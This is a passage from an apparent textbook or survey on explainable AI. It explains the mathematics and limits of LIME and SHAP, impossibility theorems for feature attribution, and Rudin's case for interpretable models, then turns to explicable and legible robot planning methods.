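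4. Weight the samples by closeness. An altered input at distance $D(x,z)$ from the original gets the weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A small $\sigma$ means that only near neighbours count.
5. Fit a linear model with few features. Its coefficients are the feature weights that the user sees.

The surrogate is the solution of

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

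The set $G$ contains the surrogates the user is willing to read, here the linear models $g(z')=w\cdot z'$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared difference between the surrogate and the model, with more weight on samples close to the input being explained. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In LIME it is zero for a surrogate with at most $K$ nonzero weights and infinite otherwise. An exact solution would take too long, so the program first picks $K$ features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. In 2016 this took under three seconds on a laptop for a model of 1,000 decision trees, with 5,000 samples, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

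Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. The words with large weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either view. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

They also name two limits. The simplified input may not be able to represent what the model relies on. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no set of patches can show that. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will fit it well. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the samples and showing it to the user.

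Tables of numbers need an extra step, because deleting an income makes no sense. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the standard software divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, and draws new values from randomly chosen bins. A feature's entry is 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the applicant's. The explanation therefore gives a weight to "income between 30,000 and 40,000" rather than to income itself.

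Surrogates are older than LIME. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed in the mid-1990s, queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree that imitates it over all inputs. A tree small enough to read may imitate a complicated network poorly, and LIME avoids this problem by imitating the model only near one input. Anchors, which Ribeiro and his co-authors published in 2018, also perturbs the input but returns an if-then rule, such as "if she has missed a payment, the model refuses". The rule should hold for nearly all perturbed inputs that meet its condition, so the condition shows where the explanation applies, which a list of weights does not.

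### Shapley values

LIME leaves the kernel width and the distance measure to the user. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted weights that follow from stated conditions instead. Their method, SHAP, is based on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work in game theory, which showed how to divide a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is there. SHAP treats the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

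Imagine revealing the applicant's features to the model one at a time and noting how much the output changes at each step. The change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. For $M$ features,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ runs over all groups of features that exclude feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

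Lundberg and Lee show that three conditions single out these values among all explanations that add up one number per feature:

- Local accuracy: the feature weights and a base value $\phi_0$ add up to the model's output for this input.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the simplified input gets a weight of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its weight does not fall.

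LIME's surrogate also adds up one number per feature, so with the usual settings it must violate local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee worked out which settings would repair this. The program drops $\Omega$ and gives a sample with $|z'|$ features present the weight

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

LIME's regression then returns the Shapley values. With four features, a sample's weight is 1/4 if one or three features are present and 1/8 if two are. The weight is infinite if all or none are present, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly in those two cases. LIME's own weighting gives the sample with no features present the lowest weight, because it is the farthest from the input. A SHAP explanation is therefore "local" only in that it concerns one input, since it depends as much on how the model behaves when every feature is missing as when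 every feature is present.

Most models cannot accept missing inputs, so SHAP has to put something in place of an absent feature. Its definition uses the model's average output over people who have the same values for the features that are present. This average is hard to estimate, so programs usually draw the absent features from the training data as if they were independent of the rest, or insert their average values. The choice can greatly change the explanation. Suppose half the bank's applicants have high incomes and live in one postcode, while the others have low incomes and live in another. The model outputs 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and ignores the postcode. For a high-income applicant, the definition gives income and postcode 0.25 each, because her postcode reveals her income. With independent draws, income gets 0.5 and the postcode gets 0.

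The second answer seems the faithful one, because the model doesn't use the postcode in its computation. But independent draws pair high incomes with the poorer postcode, a combination that never appeared in the training data, and a more complicated model might output anything for it. The three conditions don't settle which answer is right, because they single out one set of weights only after someone has decided what "absent" means.

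### Two models with the same weights

Suppose the bank's model uses two yes/no features of an applicant, steady income and collateral. A man with both applies, and the model outputs 1, which means approval. He wants to know whether he could sell his collateral and still get the loan. The model might approve only applicants who have both features, or it might approve anyone who has at least one.

If all four possible inputs count equally, least squares gives these surrogates:

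| Steady income | Collateral | Model needing both | Its surrogate | Model needing either | Its surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| no | no | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both surrogates give each feature a slope of 0.5 and differ only in the constant term, which a list of feature weights leaves out. Both are also off by 0.25 on every input, so reporting the error would not help the man either.

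The Shapley values are also the same if an absent feature counts as a "no". When both features are necessary, the first one revealed adds 0 and the second adds 1, and the reverse is true when either is enough. Each feature therefore gets 0.5 in both models, averaged over the two orders. But if the man sells his collateral, he loses approval under the model that requires both features and keeps it under the other.

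Other settings can separate these two models. If LIME halves a sample's weight for each feature that differs from the man's, the slopes become 2/3 for the model needing both and 1/3 for the model needing either. As the kernel narrows further, they approach 1 and 0, the true effects of losing one feature. SHAP also separates the models if it replaces absent features with an even mix of yes and no, giving values of 0.375 and 0.125. But with this setting, SHAP fails to separate a different pair. A model that outputs 1 for applicants with both features and 2/3 for everyone else also gives each feature 0.125, and its average output is 0.75, the same as that of the model needing either. Selling the collateral would lower the man's score by a third under this new model, but would not change it under the model needing either.

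The weights fail here because the features interact, and one number per feature cannot represent an interaction. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for the two features, the model that requires both is $x_1x_2$ and the model that requires either is $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. A surrogate that included the product $x_1x_2$ would fit both models exactly. But thirty features have 435 such products, which is far too many to read.

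### What LIME's weights converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, asked what LIME does to a model simple enough to need no explanation. They assumed that the model is linear and that LIME draws its samples from a normal distribution. They also left out the penalty $\Omega$ and measured closeness on the original values, where LIME's default compares only the bins. As the number of samples grows, the weight of feature $j$ then settles at a value that amounts to

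$$\beta_j=a_j\,\big(\bar x_j^{\,\text{in}}-\bar x_j^{\,\text{out}}\big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the model's own coefficient for the feature. The two averages are over samples inside and outside the applicant's bin, and samples closer to the applicant count more. If the model doesn't use a feature, $a_j$ is zero, so in this setting LIME's weight for that feature is also zero, apart from some sampling noise.

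However, the difference in the brackets can be zero even for a feature that matters. Suppose the model adds one point for every 1,000 of income, and the applicant's bin runs from 30,000 to 40,000. If sampled incomes average 35,000 inside the bin and 50,000 outside it, the weight on her income is −15. If the high and low incomes outside the bin also average 35,000, the weight is zero, even though every extra 1,000 would raise her score. The kernel width shifts these averages, so some widths can give an important feature a weight of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with the model $10x_1-10x_2$ and eight unused features. With a kernel width of 1, the weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally. With a width of 0.53, the second weight disappeared.

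The surrogate's prediction is also generally wrong for the input it explains. In this setting, it returns the model's output for someone whose features equal the weighted averages of the applicant's bins, because it has no information about where in each bin her values fall. The assumptions are narrow, but the paper argues that a method that performs badly on a linear model is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

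Their follow-up paper drops most of the simplifications and studies the software's default settings. Features the model doesn't use still get zero weight, and weights can still cancel out for some kernel widths. Two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, but two who differ by a few euros across a bin boundary can get completely different ones. For models built from decision trees, LIME can produce misleading artefacts. The results for text and images are more favourable. The companion study *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that the weights are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, a patch's weight resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.

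These results describe the limit of many samples, and a real run may be far from that limit. *GLIME* (2023) proves an upper bound on the number of samples needed for the weights to settle. The bound grows by a factor of more than 16 with each added feature, though fewer samples may be enough. Still, *Which LIME Should I Trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists instability among the method's known problems.

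The default kernel is also wider than the word "local" suggests. Its width for $n$ features is $\tfrac34\sqrt n$, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026) say in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* cannot count as truly local. With binned features, a sample that differs from the applicant in every feature keeps about 41% of the full weight, however many features there are. Shrestha and colleagues instead draw samples directly from the neighbourhood and fit a surrogate made of joined line segments, which can include interactions. Across five data sets, its error was on average 65% lower than LIME's. However, they measured the error on samples drawn in the same way as their method's training samples, which gives it an advantage over LIME. A surrogate with bends and interactions is also harder to read than a linear one.

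### The impossibility theorems

A user who sees a positive weight for income will probably conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) treats this inference as a statistical test. The user must decide from the feature weights alone between two hypotheses about the model near this input, for instance that its output rises with income or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are how often the test is right when one hypothesis is true and when the other is. Random guessing always gives rates that add up to 1. The theorem states that for a certain class of methods, no way of reading the weights can guarantee a higher sum.

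The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's weight depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but LIME does not, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

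The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the last condition. The example with two yes/no features illustrates the theorem but isn't covered by it, because those features don't vary continuously.

The proof is easy to follow with one feature, where the Shapley value is the model's output for the applicant minus the average output over the baseline. One model's output can rise with income near the applicant's while another's falls. Both can still output 0.6 for her and average 0.4 over all applicants, because their outputs for people far from her can take whatever values are needed. Income gets a weight of +0.2 in both models. This weight compares her output with the average and doesn't show how a raise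 would change it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair exists for any two kinds of local behaviour and any value of the weight.

A zero weight can also mislead, because a feature can get one even when the model depends on it. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the Shapley value as the model's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets a Shapley value of zero for income, even if her score would rise steeply with a higher income.

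The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages. For the simple models $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they show that under a mild condition on the baseline the weight has the wrong sign at $x=1$ at least a quarter of the time. SHAP also came close to random guessing in most of their tests on trained networks. These results weaken the objection that the bank's model may be better behaved than the ones in the proof, though someone who knows the model is nearly linear can still learn more from the weights than the theorem allows.

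*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that linear feature attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but attributions to groups of features can succeed.

For small enough changes, the plain gradient answers the question correctly. For larger ones, the bank can query the model directly, for example by resubmitting the application with a higher income to see whether a raise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many such queries are needed if the output never changes faster than the input. Suppose the bank wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting the effect with five queries and no false alarms. For ten features that may change together, a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.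 Direct queries therefore work well for a specific question about one or two features, but they can't replace a general list of what mattered.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If the bank's model were a short list of rules, the man with the collateral could read the rules and see whether he needs both features or whether either one is enough. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that banks, courts and hospitals should use such models instead of trying to explain complicated ones.

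Part of her argument is that explanations "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are false, and nobody knows which. Even good agreement is not enough, because a surrogate can reach the same outputs from different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so the fitted model could use race even if COMPAS does not. The postcode in the earlier example got its 0.25 in the same way. She prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions".

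She also argues that complicated models often have no advantage, because in her experience simple and complex methods perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped her team correct the data and improved the predictions much more. She also cites a model of reoffending that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, these three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain an error.

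A program called CORELS found the three rules. It minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule, so with $\lambda=0.01$ an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin admits that such searches are computationally hard, that they need expertise many organisations lack, and that a company can hardly sell three rules. She therefore proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) would require deployers to show that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and expects that this would rule out black boxes for most high-stakes decisions.

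Her claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong for local surrogates. A surrogate that matches the model near one applicant does not make the model redundant, since the bank still needs it for everyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues aimed only for faithfulness near the input. In practice, though, the results of Garreau and von Luxburg support her claim, because LIME fails to achieve even this local faithfulness on linear models.

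Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that surrogates only approximate the model but argue that they are still useful. They argue that we rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. A doctor who can predict how a system's output will respond to different inputs understands the system to some degree, even if she learned this from an inaccurate explanation. They cite experiments in which explanations improved such predictions or helped doctors decide when to overrule the system. They also suggest combining explanations with information about how the developers built and tested the system, since a feature weight alone cannot justify a diagnosis.

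This defence depends on the explanation predicting the right thing, and his two weights of 0.5 would not help the man with the collateral. The defence is more persuasive for X-ray images, where a readable model of equal accuracy may not exist, than for loan decisions based on a few dozen meaningful features. For loans, Rudin's weaker proposal seems hard to reject, because a bank that has never tried an interpretable model cannot know what it gains from its black box. But adopting a better model for future applicants would not explain the refusals already made with the old one.

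## Theory: planning what an observer expects

Unlike a local surrogate, a planner can take observers into account before the robot acts. To do this, it needs two planning models, the robot's own and one that describes the robot as the observer imagines it.

### The robot's model and the observer's model

The robot's own model is $M_R$ and the observer's model is $M_H$. Work on explicable plans usually assumes that the observer knows the starting state and the goal, so the two models differ only in their actions. For the delivery robot, the models differ over the door, so the best plan is the short corridor (40) in $M_H$ and the long corridor (70) in $M_R$.

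*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* puts the problem in terms of cost. Let $\pi_R$ be the optimal plan in $M_R$ and $\pi_H$ the optimal plan in $M_H$. The robot's plan is inexplicable when

$$C_H(\pi_R) > C_H(\pi_H)$$

where $C_H$ is the cost of a plan in the observer's model. Here 70 is more than 40, so the office worker sees a robot wasting 30 units for no reason. The true cost of opening the door, which is infinite, doesn't appear in the comparison. On this definition a plan is explicable if its cost in the observer's model is close to the lowest possible there.

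The observer may also underestimate the machine. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, precisely calculated moves. This may be the best way to change lanes given the car's sensors and steering, but a passenger who assumes the car has roughly human abilities will think it reckless.

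The planner can't simply use $M_H$ and do what people expect, because the optimal plan in the office worker's model goes through a closed door. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore use the observer's model only as a guide and search among plans that the robot can carry out.

### Cost plus weighted distance

Zhang and colleagues, who came up with the robot that darkens a room, proposed to choose the plan

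$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\; C_R(\pi) + \alpha\, D(\pi,\pi_H)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the plans that work in $M_R$. The first term is the plan's cost to the robot, $D$ is its distance from the expected plan, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much cost the robot should accept to reduce that distance.

Suppose that breaking the bulbs has a cost of 2 and a distance of 0.9, while switching off the lights has a cost of 4 and a distance of 0. The totals, $2+0.9\alpha$ and 4, are equal at $\alpha = 2/0.9 \approx 2.22$. The planner chooses to break the bulbs when $\alpha$ is below that value and to switch off the lights when it is above. If adjusting the blinds has a cost of 5 and is as expected as switching off the lights, the planner never chooses it.

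The formula does not specify how to measure $D$. Researchers have measured it by asking people what each action seems to be for, and by comparing the robot's plan with plans generated from the observer's model.

### Asking people what each action is for

Zhang and colleagues assume that people make sense of a plan by assigning its actions to larger tasks. Their example is a rover that must fill a storage area and observe two locations. A person watching it can label each action "collect", "store" or "observe", or leave the label empty if the action seems to serve no task. The rover drives to a box and loads it, which is clearly collecting. A storage area is nearby, so the person expects the rover to go there next. Instead it drives towards one of the locations, which surprises the person but makes sense as observing. Then it turns round and drives back, and the person leaves this action unlabelled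 because it seems to serve no task.

A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. If the rover's plan consisted of these four actions, its explicability would be 3/4. One minus the explicability can serve as the distance in the objective.

The planner has to predict the labels because it needs them before the robot acts. Zhang and colleagues do this with a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence at once, so the label of one action can depend on its neighbours. The model learns from plans that people have labelled. Its inputs are the actions and the resulting states, and can include how smoothly the robot moves or how close it comes to a person. The planner can then use the predicted labels to pick the best of several finished plans or to guide its search from the start.

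In simulations, Zhang and colleagues trained this model on 1,000 rover plans that a program had labelled by fixed rules. Its predictions of explicability for new plans were rough, generally between half and one and a half times the true value. Having the planner favour plans whose next task people could foresee also raised explicability. This made plans only modestly longer, adding between 0.4% and 12% more steps on average, depending on the trial.

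However, the share of labelled actions only shows whether people can make out a purpose, so it can be high for a plan that nobody expected or wanted. If we ask someone what task a robot serves by breaking a light bulb, they will probably answer "darkening the room", and the plan gets a perfect score. The rover's surprising drive to the observation site likewise counts as explicable. The measure also counts every unlabelled action equally, whether the rover hesitates for a moment or drives into a wall.

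### Measuring the distance between plans

Kulkarni and colleagues assume that someone can write down $M_H$. A planner then uses it to generate the plans the observer would expect, and the program compares the robot's plan with the nearest expected plan in three ways.

The action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans, $A_R$ and $A_H$:

$$\delta_A = 1-\frac{|A_R\cap A_H|}{|A_R\cup A_H|}$$

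The causal-link distance applies the same formula to causal links, which join two successive actions when the first brings about a condition that the second needs. The state distance uses the formula to compare the situations that the two plans have produced after each step, then averages the results. If one plan is longer, each extra step counts as a distance of 1.

Suppose a car moves into the left lane in three small movements and then switches on its indicator, but the observer expects the indicator first. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0. If the observer's model requires the car to signal before it moves over, the expected plan has one causal link from the signal to the first movement and two between the movements. The actual plan has only the two between the movements, so the causal-link distance is 1/3. If we describe each state by the car's position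 and whether the indicator is on, the two plans agree only after the fourth step, so the state distance is 3/4. No single distance is enough, since the action distance is 0 despite the mistake.

To combine the three distances, Kulkarni and colleagues had people mark each action in a set of plans as explicable or not, then fitted models to predict the resulting scores from the distances. They call the predicted score an "explicability distance", although a higher value means a more explicable plan. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores for driving plans and 75% for a delivery robot. A linear formula accounted for only 54% and 31%, so people don't seem to add up the three distances with fixed weights. The researchers trained a separate forest for each setting, and a new kind of task would presumably need new ratings.

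Sreedharan and colleagues mention a simpler distance, the difference in cost between the two plans, which needs no ratings. To use it, we must assume that we know the observer's costs exactly and that nothing else about the plan matters to the observer. In the lane change, the actions might cost the same in any order, which would make the difference zero.

### Reconciliation search

Kulkarni and colleagues use the fitted score in what they call reconciliation search. The program keeps a list of partial plans. It repeatedly takes the one with the highest score, extends it by each action the robot could take next, and discards extensions whose cost exceeds a fixed limit. It scores a partial plan by comparing it with a way of reaching the same state in the observer's model. When a plan reaches the goal, the program saves it and keeps searching.

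A planner that only minimises cost can stop searching much sooner, because costs add up and a partial plan that already costs more than a finished one can never beat it. The share of explicable actions, however, can rise or fall with every step. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a car that turns left, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The share is 1 after the turn and still 1 after the parking, since every action so far makes sense, but it falls to 2/3 when the car signals late.

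Suppose the car's goal is to be parked with the indicator on, and another plan begins with a puzzling action followed by three sensible ones. Its score rises from 0 to 1/2, 2/3 and finally 3/4. (One more puzzling action would lower it to 3/5.) The search extends the first plan because its score of 1 is higher than 0, and continues with it at 2/3, so it finishes that plan before exploring the rest of the second. Stopping there would return the worse plan, so the search continues until it has covered all the plans within the cost limit that don't revisit a state, and it can report better ones as it finds them.

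This procedure doesn't quite minimise the weighted sum. It chooses the next partial plan by score alone and uses cost only as a limit. If the limit is generous, the highest-scoring plan may have a much higher cost than one that is nearly as explicable.

In the driving simulations, the explicable plan cost no more than the optimal one in six of 13 test problems, and more in the other seven. In those six, several plans tied for the lowest cost, and a planner that minimizes only cost won't necessarily choose the one people would understand. When the delivery robot had to bring both a drink and an electronic device, its explicable plan always cost more, because people expected it to carry them on separate trips.

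### Limiting the cost to the robot

The weight $\alpha$ is hard to set because cost and distance have different units. Suppose the designer of the room-darkening robot is worried about the bulbs and sets $\alpha$ to 100. The plan involving the bulbs now has a total of 92, so the planner will accept any fully expected plan that costs less than 92, however bad the reason for that cost.

*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) shows how this can become dangerous. A robot arm has to hand a box to a person. It can put the box at a near spot, where it might knock over a cup, or at a more distant one. The near spot is fine if the cup is empty, but if the cup is full, the spill could cause an electric shock. The person can't tell whether the cup is full and expects the near spot in both cases. A planner with a large $\alpha$ may therefore choose the near spot even when the cup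 is full.

They replace the weight with a limit. Because actions can have uncertain results, the planner looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Write $V_R^\pi(s)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ in the robot's model, with later rewards counting for less, and $V_H^\pi(s)$ for the same quantity in the observer's model. The planner maximises $V_H^\pi$ subject to

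$$V_R^\pi(s)\;\ge\;\delta\,V_R^*(s)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

where $V_R^*$ is the best achievable value and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Say the distant spot is worth 10, and the near spot is worth 9.8 with an empty cup and 6 with a full one. With $\delta=0.9$ the robot may use the near spot only if the cup is empty, no matter how strongly the person expects it. (The formula assumes positive values. If the best value were −10, the limit would be −9 and no policy could meet it.)

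There may be no single best policy under this limit, because different policies may fit expectations best from different starting states. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good from every state and better from at least one. The exact algorithm returns every permitted policy that no other permitted policy dominates. It starts with the robot's own optimal policy and swaps in worse actions one at a time, abandoning a branch as soon as the policy breaks the limit in any state. Hanni and colleagues prove that this finds the whole set. Even ten states with four actions each allow over a million policies, so they first rule out any action that would break the limit by itself. They also offer a faster search that returns one policy from the set.

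The word "safe" depends on Hanni and colleagues' explicit assumption that unsafe behaviour has a low expected reward in the robot's model. If an engineer forgets to include electric shocks in the model, $\delta$ does not protect against them. The limit also allows rare disasters because it applies to an average. If the near spot is otherwise worth 10 and carries a 1% chance of an accident that reduces the reward by 50, its expected value is 9.5, which passes the limit of 9. Hanni and colleagues leave criteria that consider how much outcomes vary to future work.

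### Observers whose beliefs change

So far $M_H$ has stayed fixed while the robot acts. But after the office worker watches the robot turn away from one door, he will be less surprised when it turns away from the next.

*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) describes a robot that must fetch four valuables, A to D, from a burning building. Its supervisor expects the shortest route, which collects them in the order D, C, A, B. The robot is sensitive to heat and avoids long corridors near a fire, so its best order is C, D, A, B. When it goes to C first, the supervisor may conclude that it is avoiding fire. Its later trip to A, through a short passage beside a fire, then looks inconsistent. The order C, D, B, A is slightly worse for the robot but avoids that passage too, so it fits what the supervisor has just learned.

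To plan for this, the robot keeps a probability for each model that the observer might hold and updates it after each action. Hanni and Zhang also drop the assumption that the observer expects only optimal plans. The observer thinks a plan less likely the more it costs:

$$P(\pi\mid M)\;\propto\; e^{-\beta\,(C_M(\pi)-C_M^*)}$$

Here $C_M^*$ is the lowest possible cost in model $M$, and a large $\beta$ means that the observer expects nearly optimal behaviour. With $\beta=0.1$, an office worker who is sure that the robot opens doors gives the long corridor, which costs 30 more, a probability of about 5%. One who is sure that it can't open doors gives it 100%. Suppose he is 80% confident that it can. He then expects the detour with a probability of about 24%. Once he has seen it, Bayes' rule raises his belief that the robot can't open doors from 20% to 84%, and at a similar door he would expect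 a detour with a probability of about 85%. (The update that Hanni and Zhang use is more elaborate, but it has the same effect of making later actions depend on what earlier ones revealed.)

The planner scores a plan by averaging how well each action fits the observer's beliefs at that step, then subtracting a weighted cost. It can therefore accept one surprising action that makes the rest of the plan understandable. This makes explicable planning similar to legible planning, in which the robot acts to inform the observer.

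Hanni and Zhang tested the method on four simulated block-stacking problems. Its plans cost 4, 6, 8 and 8 units, compared with 6, 7, 10 and 9 for plans made by treating the observer as fixed. But few plans were within the cost threshold, and the method mostly returned the robot's optimal plan, so these results are little evidence of how it would perform on harder problems. The observer might be wrong about four features, which makes 16 possible models, and 30 such features would make over a billion.

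The observer may also hold a model that isn't on the list. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a formulation with a catch-all model, which represents the observer's sense that none of the usual explanations fits. A plan is then explicable if it keeps the observer's belief on the ordinary model rather than the catch-all.

### Learned policies

The methods so far assume that someone has written down the robot's model. In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang extend the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program finds a policy by trial and error. People compare examples of the robot's behaviour, and the program uses their preferences to learn a reward that is higher for behaviour they expect. It then trains the policy on this reward together with the robot's own reward. The method doesn't try to recover the observer's beliefs about actions and goals separately.

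The combination again requires a weight, with the same drawback as before. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) instead sets limits on the safety risk and on how much worse the robot may do its task. The safety limit has to apply during and after training, because a robot that learns by trial and error can knock over the cup while learning.

### Where the observer's model comes from

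This approach depends on knowing what the observer expects, which can't be observed directly, as Zhang and colleagues themselves point out. The observer's model may not use the same terms as the robot's. Someone watching the rover may think only of "collecting" and not care which box it collects. If the estimate of those expectations is wrong, the robot follows a less efficient plan that still looks odd.

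Their own reply is to learn the labels directly, without writing down a model of the beliefs behind them, but the labels still come from particular people. Sreedharan and colleagues reply that expectations are often known. Factories and households have norms for how to do a job. In a search and rescue mission, the human and the robot may start with the same map, and their models diverge only as the robot's sensors pick up more. For simple movements, it is reasonable to assume people expect a straight line.

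Driving also has norms, but Kulkarni and colleagues still found disagreement among drivers. They built $M_H$ for their car by asking 20 licensed drivers eight questions and using the majority's answer to each. Opinion on two questions was so divided that they left them out of the model. One was whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to swerve from the centre of its lane, to which 11 of the 20 said no. Between 15 and 20 drivers agreed with each of five other statements, but if the answers were independent, fewer than half of the drivers would have agreed with all five, so a model built from majority opinions may describe few real people.

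A planner could use Hanni and Zhang's probabilities to represent a mixed audience instead of uncertainty about one person. It would choose the plan that fits expectations best on average. But if 12 people in an office expect one route and eight expect another, any route will puzzle at least eight of them, however much data the planner has about them.

Even a correct $M_H$ doesn't determine what the observer will predict, because people don't work out optimal plans in their heads. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that most methods assume perfectly rational observers. The formula with $\beta$ relaxes this assumption, but it still treats mistakes as less likely the more they worsen the plan. But an office worker who always forgets that there is a second staircase will make the same mistake however bad the resulting route is.

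Sometimes the planner knows exactly what people expect, but the robot can't do it at an acceptable cost. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest changing the environment, which is most worthwhile when the robot repeats the same task many times. If the office installed an automatic door, the short corridor would cost 40 in both models, and the robot's optimal plan would be the one the office worker expected.

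## Theory: revealing the goal early and correcting the observer's model

An automatic door would make the robot's route less surprising, but the office worker still wouldn't know where the robot is going. If the kitchen is next to the mail room, a robot in the short corridor could be heading for either. An explicable plan only has to fit his expectations, while a legible one lets him infer the destination. A plan can also be predictable, meaning he can work out the rest of it once he knows the goal.

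Dragan and Srinivasa compare legibility and predictability to handwriting. We write legibly when someone else will read it, but a friend who opened our diary would expect our usual hurried handwriting. Legibility is about inferring the goal from the action, as when someone sees beans going into a grinder and infers that the goal is coffee. With predictability, the observer already knows the goal is coffee and expects the beans to go into the grinder.

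### Inferring the goal from part of a movement

Dragan and colleagues assume that the observer expects the robot to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path. If he knows the goal, he predicts the cheapest path to it, so the most predictable motion is the one with the lowest cost. If he doesn't know the goal, he reasons backwards with Bayes' rule and treats costlier paths as exponentially less likely. In principle he has to consider every way the robot could continue. The usual simplification counts only the cheapest continuation to each goal:

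$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})\;\propto\;P(G)\,\exp\!\big(-[\,C(\xi_{S\to Q})+V_G(Q)-V_G(S)\,]\big)$$

Here $\xi_{S\to Q}$ is the movement so far, from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$, and $C$ is its cost. $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to goal $G$. The square brackets therefore contain the extra cost, which is how much the robot's total cost of reaching $G$ will exceed the minimum.

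Suppose a robot starts at (0,0) on a grid, where each step counts as 1. Goal A is at (−1,3) and goal B is at (1,3), each four steps away, and the observer thinks they are equally likely. If the robot first moves up, both goals are three steps away and the observer learns nothing. If it first moves left, A is three steps away and B is five. Going to B would now take six steps in total, two more than necessary. The weights are $e^0=1$ for A and $e^{-2}\approx0.135$ for B, so A has a probability of 1/1.135, or 0.88.

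A robot going to A needs one step left and three up, in any order, and all four orders cost the same. A planner that only minimises cost might take the left step last, which would leave the observer at 0.5 until the robot arrived. To tell these plans apart, Dragan and colleagues average the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid\xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

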